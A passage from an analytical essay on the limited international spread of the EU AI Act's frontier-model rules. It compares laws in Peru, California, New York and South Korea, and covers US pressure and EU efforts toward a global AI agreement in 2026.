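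Smaller countries went further. CEPA cites Peru, whose two AI laws resemble the EU's, though analysts doubt that Peru can supervise compliance, and Privacy Laws & Business describes Chile as copying the EU. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area, which takes over much of the EU's market law, so this is more an extension of the Act's territory than a case of another government choosing the EU's rules. Switzerland, which is outside that area, decided against a general AI law and plans small changes to existing laws.

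Bologa gives several explanations for the Act's lack of imitators. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a way that even EU lawyers find hard to follow. The EU also legislated before international talks had produced common principles, and its rules make companies pay for assessments before they sell anything. These explanations work well for the high-risk rules, which are long and depend on European product law, but much less well for Chapter V, which consists of a few short articles that another parliament could easily copy. Yet no foreign law in force has Chapter V's structure, with basic duties for every general-purpose model and additional ones for the most capable.

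### Copying or the same idea twice

Two laws can look alike because one legislature copied the other, both copied a third source, or both responded to the same events. For example, several foreign laws have computing thresholds that measure training in arithmetic operations, as the AI Act's does, which could look like European influence.

The United States was the first to use training compute as a threshold. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Spanish presidency proposed the same number for the AI Act four weeks later, and the negotiators then lowered it to 10^25. The EU may therefore have taken the idea from the United States, and California, New York and South Korea all use the American threshold of 10^26. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so that threshold now remains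 mainly in the laws of other jurisdictions.

California's SB 53 resembles the EU's code of practice more closely than any other foreign law does. Both require large developers to write a safety framework, report on new models and notify the authorities of serious incidents. But California's legislators wrote in the law's findings that major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The legislature had also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom then asked experts for recommendations, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written both bills, presented the expanded SB 53 as based on their report.

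European and American ideas still mixed, partly because some of the same people worked on both sides. Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the transparency work on the EU's code, was also a lead writer of the California report. He could carry arguments between the two documents without either being a copy of the other. Crum's expectation that regulators would selectively adopt one another's ideas fits this better than Bradford's picture of a dominant rule-maker with followers.

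New York's law has a clearer source in California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said that it built on California's framework, and later amendments brought the two closer together. This is the "California effect", in which one state's strict rules spread to others. Bradford built her theory on this older idea, and Siegmann and Anderljung mentioned it in 2022 as a way that rules other than the EU's might spread.

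The two forecasters were right that California would regulate and that the US federal government would not follow the EU. They were also right that some governments would adopt EU-inspired rules, as Peru did and, to a lesser extent, South Korea. The forecast that countries would copy the EU's rules for frontier models has so far failed in every country in the table that has passed a law, except perhaps South Korea, whose duty to manage risks throughout a model's life resembles Article 55. Brazil's bill could still change this.

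The Act was not a blueprint for the whole world when von der Leyen called it one in 2023, and it had not become one by December 2026. Engler's forecast of a limited effect held up best, although he was writing about a draft with no rules for general-purpose models.

### American pressure

The US government has given other countries a reason not to copy the EU. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes the Trump administration's preference for light oversight and suggests that influence may now run from Washington to Brussels. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* describes the US government's long-standing complaint that European platform rules and digital taxes are protectionist.

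Such pressure has helped weaken foreign copies of those platform rules. Britain, Japan and South Korea all worked on laws resembling the EU's Digital Markets Act, but CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam* reports that all three later narrowed their rules or held back from enforcing them. South Korea's government refused to move its bill forward because it feared for its trade with the United States. British regulators accepted non-binding promises from Apple and Google instead of ordering changes. A wish for faster economic growth also played a part, and it is unclear exactly how much each reason contributed.

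A government that wants to copy Chapter V would face more of the same pressure, since most developers of the largest models are American. South Korea's small fines and its delay in imposing them may partly reflect this pressure. But the Korean parliament passed the law in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, so later American pressure cannot explain the statute's contents.

In September 2026 the White House produced its own alternative. After a lunch with technology executives on the 29th, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, apparently the same pledge that Duball reported as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner. He then circulated a draft,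 and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The accord calls for developers to adopt four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timetable.

Meta had refused to sign the EU's code a year earlier, so Zuckerberg's role shows that the company preferred writing its own promises to accepting ones written by a regulator. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the EU's code but did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch.

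By Bradford's reasoning, the accord should not weaken the EU's rules in practice, because companies active in both markets have to meet the stricter standard anyway. It could have a greater effect on governments, because a minister who wants to act on frontier AI without annoying Washington can now cite a short American text that leading developers have already signed.

### The EU's search for an agreement

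In September 2026 EU leaders began pressing harder for AI rules negotiated with other governments. Von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models on 16 September (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day Euronews asked in a headline whether the EU could keep such a pledge (*Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*, 2026). The following week António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, told the United Nations that a few global companies must not regulate the industry themselves (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026). He wanted the UN to play a central role in setting standards.

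Henna Virkkunen promised to keep working for an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which she acknowledged that the United States opposed international rules because it feared they would harm innovation. Trump had called warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence a "hoax". The EU also supported a plan by Finland and Norway, which 20 other countries had signed, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

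The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the American midterm elections in November, and voter surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centres had helped them. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU then renewed its push for a global pact, expecting a weaker Trump and public anger at technology companies to make agreement easier. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with Congress but warned that it would take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argued that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and would probably happen again.

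Congress cannot conclude an international agreement on its own, however, and Trump remains president until January 2029. Such an agreement may also draw little on the AI Act. At the Paris summit in February 2025, every EU government and China supported a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Crum points out that even this declaration did not name the Act as a major source of inspiration.

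Bradford's theory may help explain the campaign for a treaty. In the 2021 interview, she expected the EU to turn to negotiation where market forces did not spread its rules to important markets, or where its own regulatory capacity was limited. Both conditions applied to frontier AI in 2026. But negotiation was not only a fallback. In the speech in which she called the Act a blueprint, von der Leyen also proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and asked for minimum global standards. A year before that, Engler had advised the EU to work with other governments instead of relying on being first.

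A negotiated agreement would also differ from a Brussels effect in who writes the rules. The EU could set the Act's 10^25 threshold and Article 55 duties without US or Chinese agreement, but in a treaty it would have to negotiate both with those governments, whose companies train most of the largest models.
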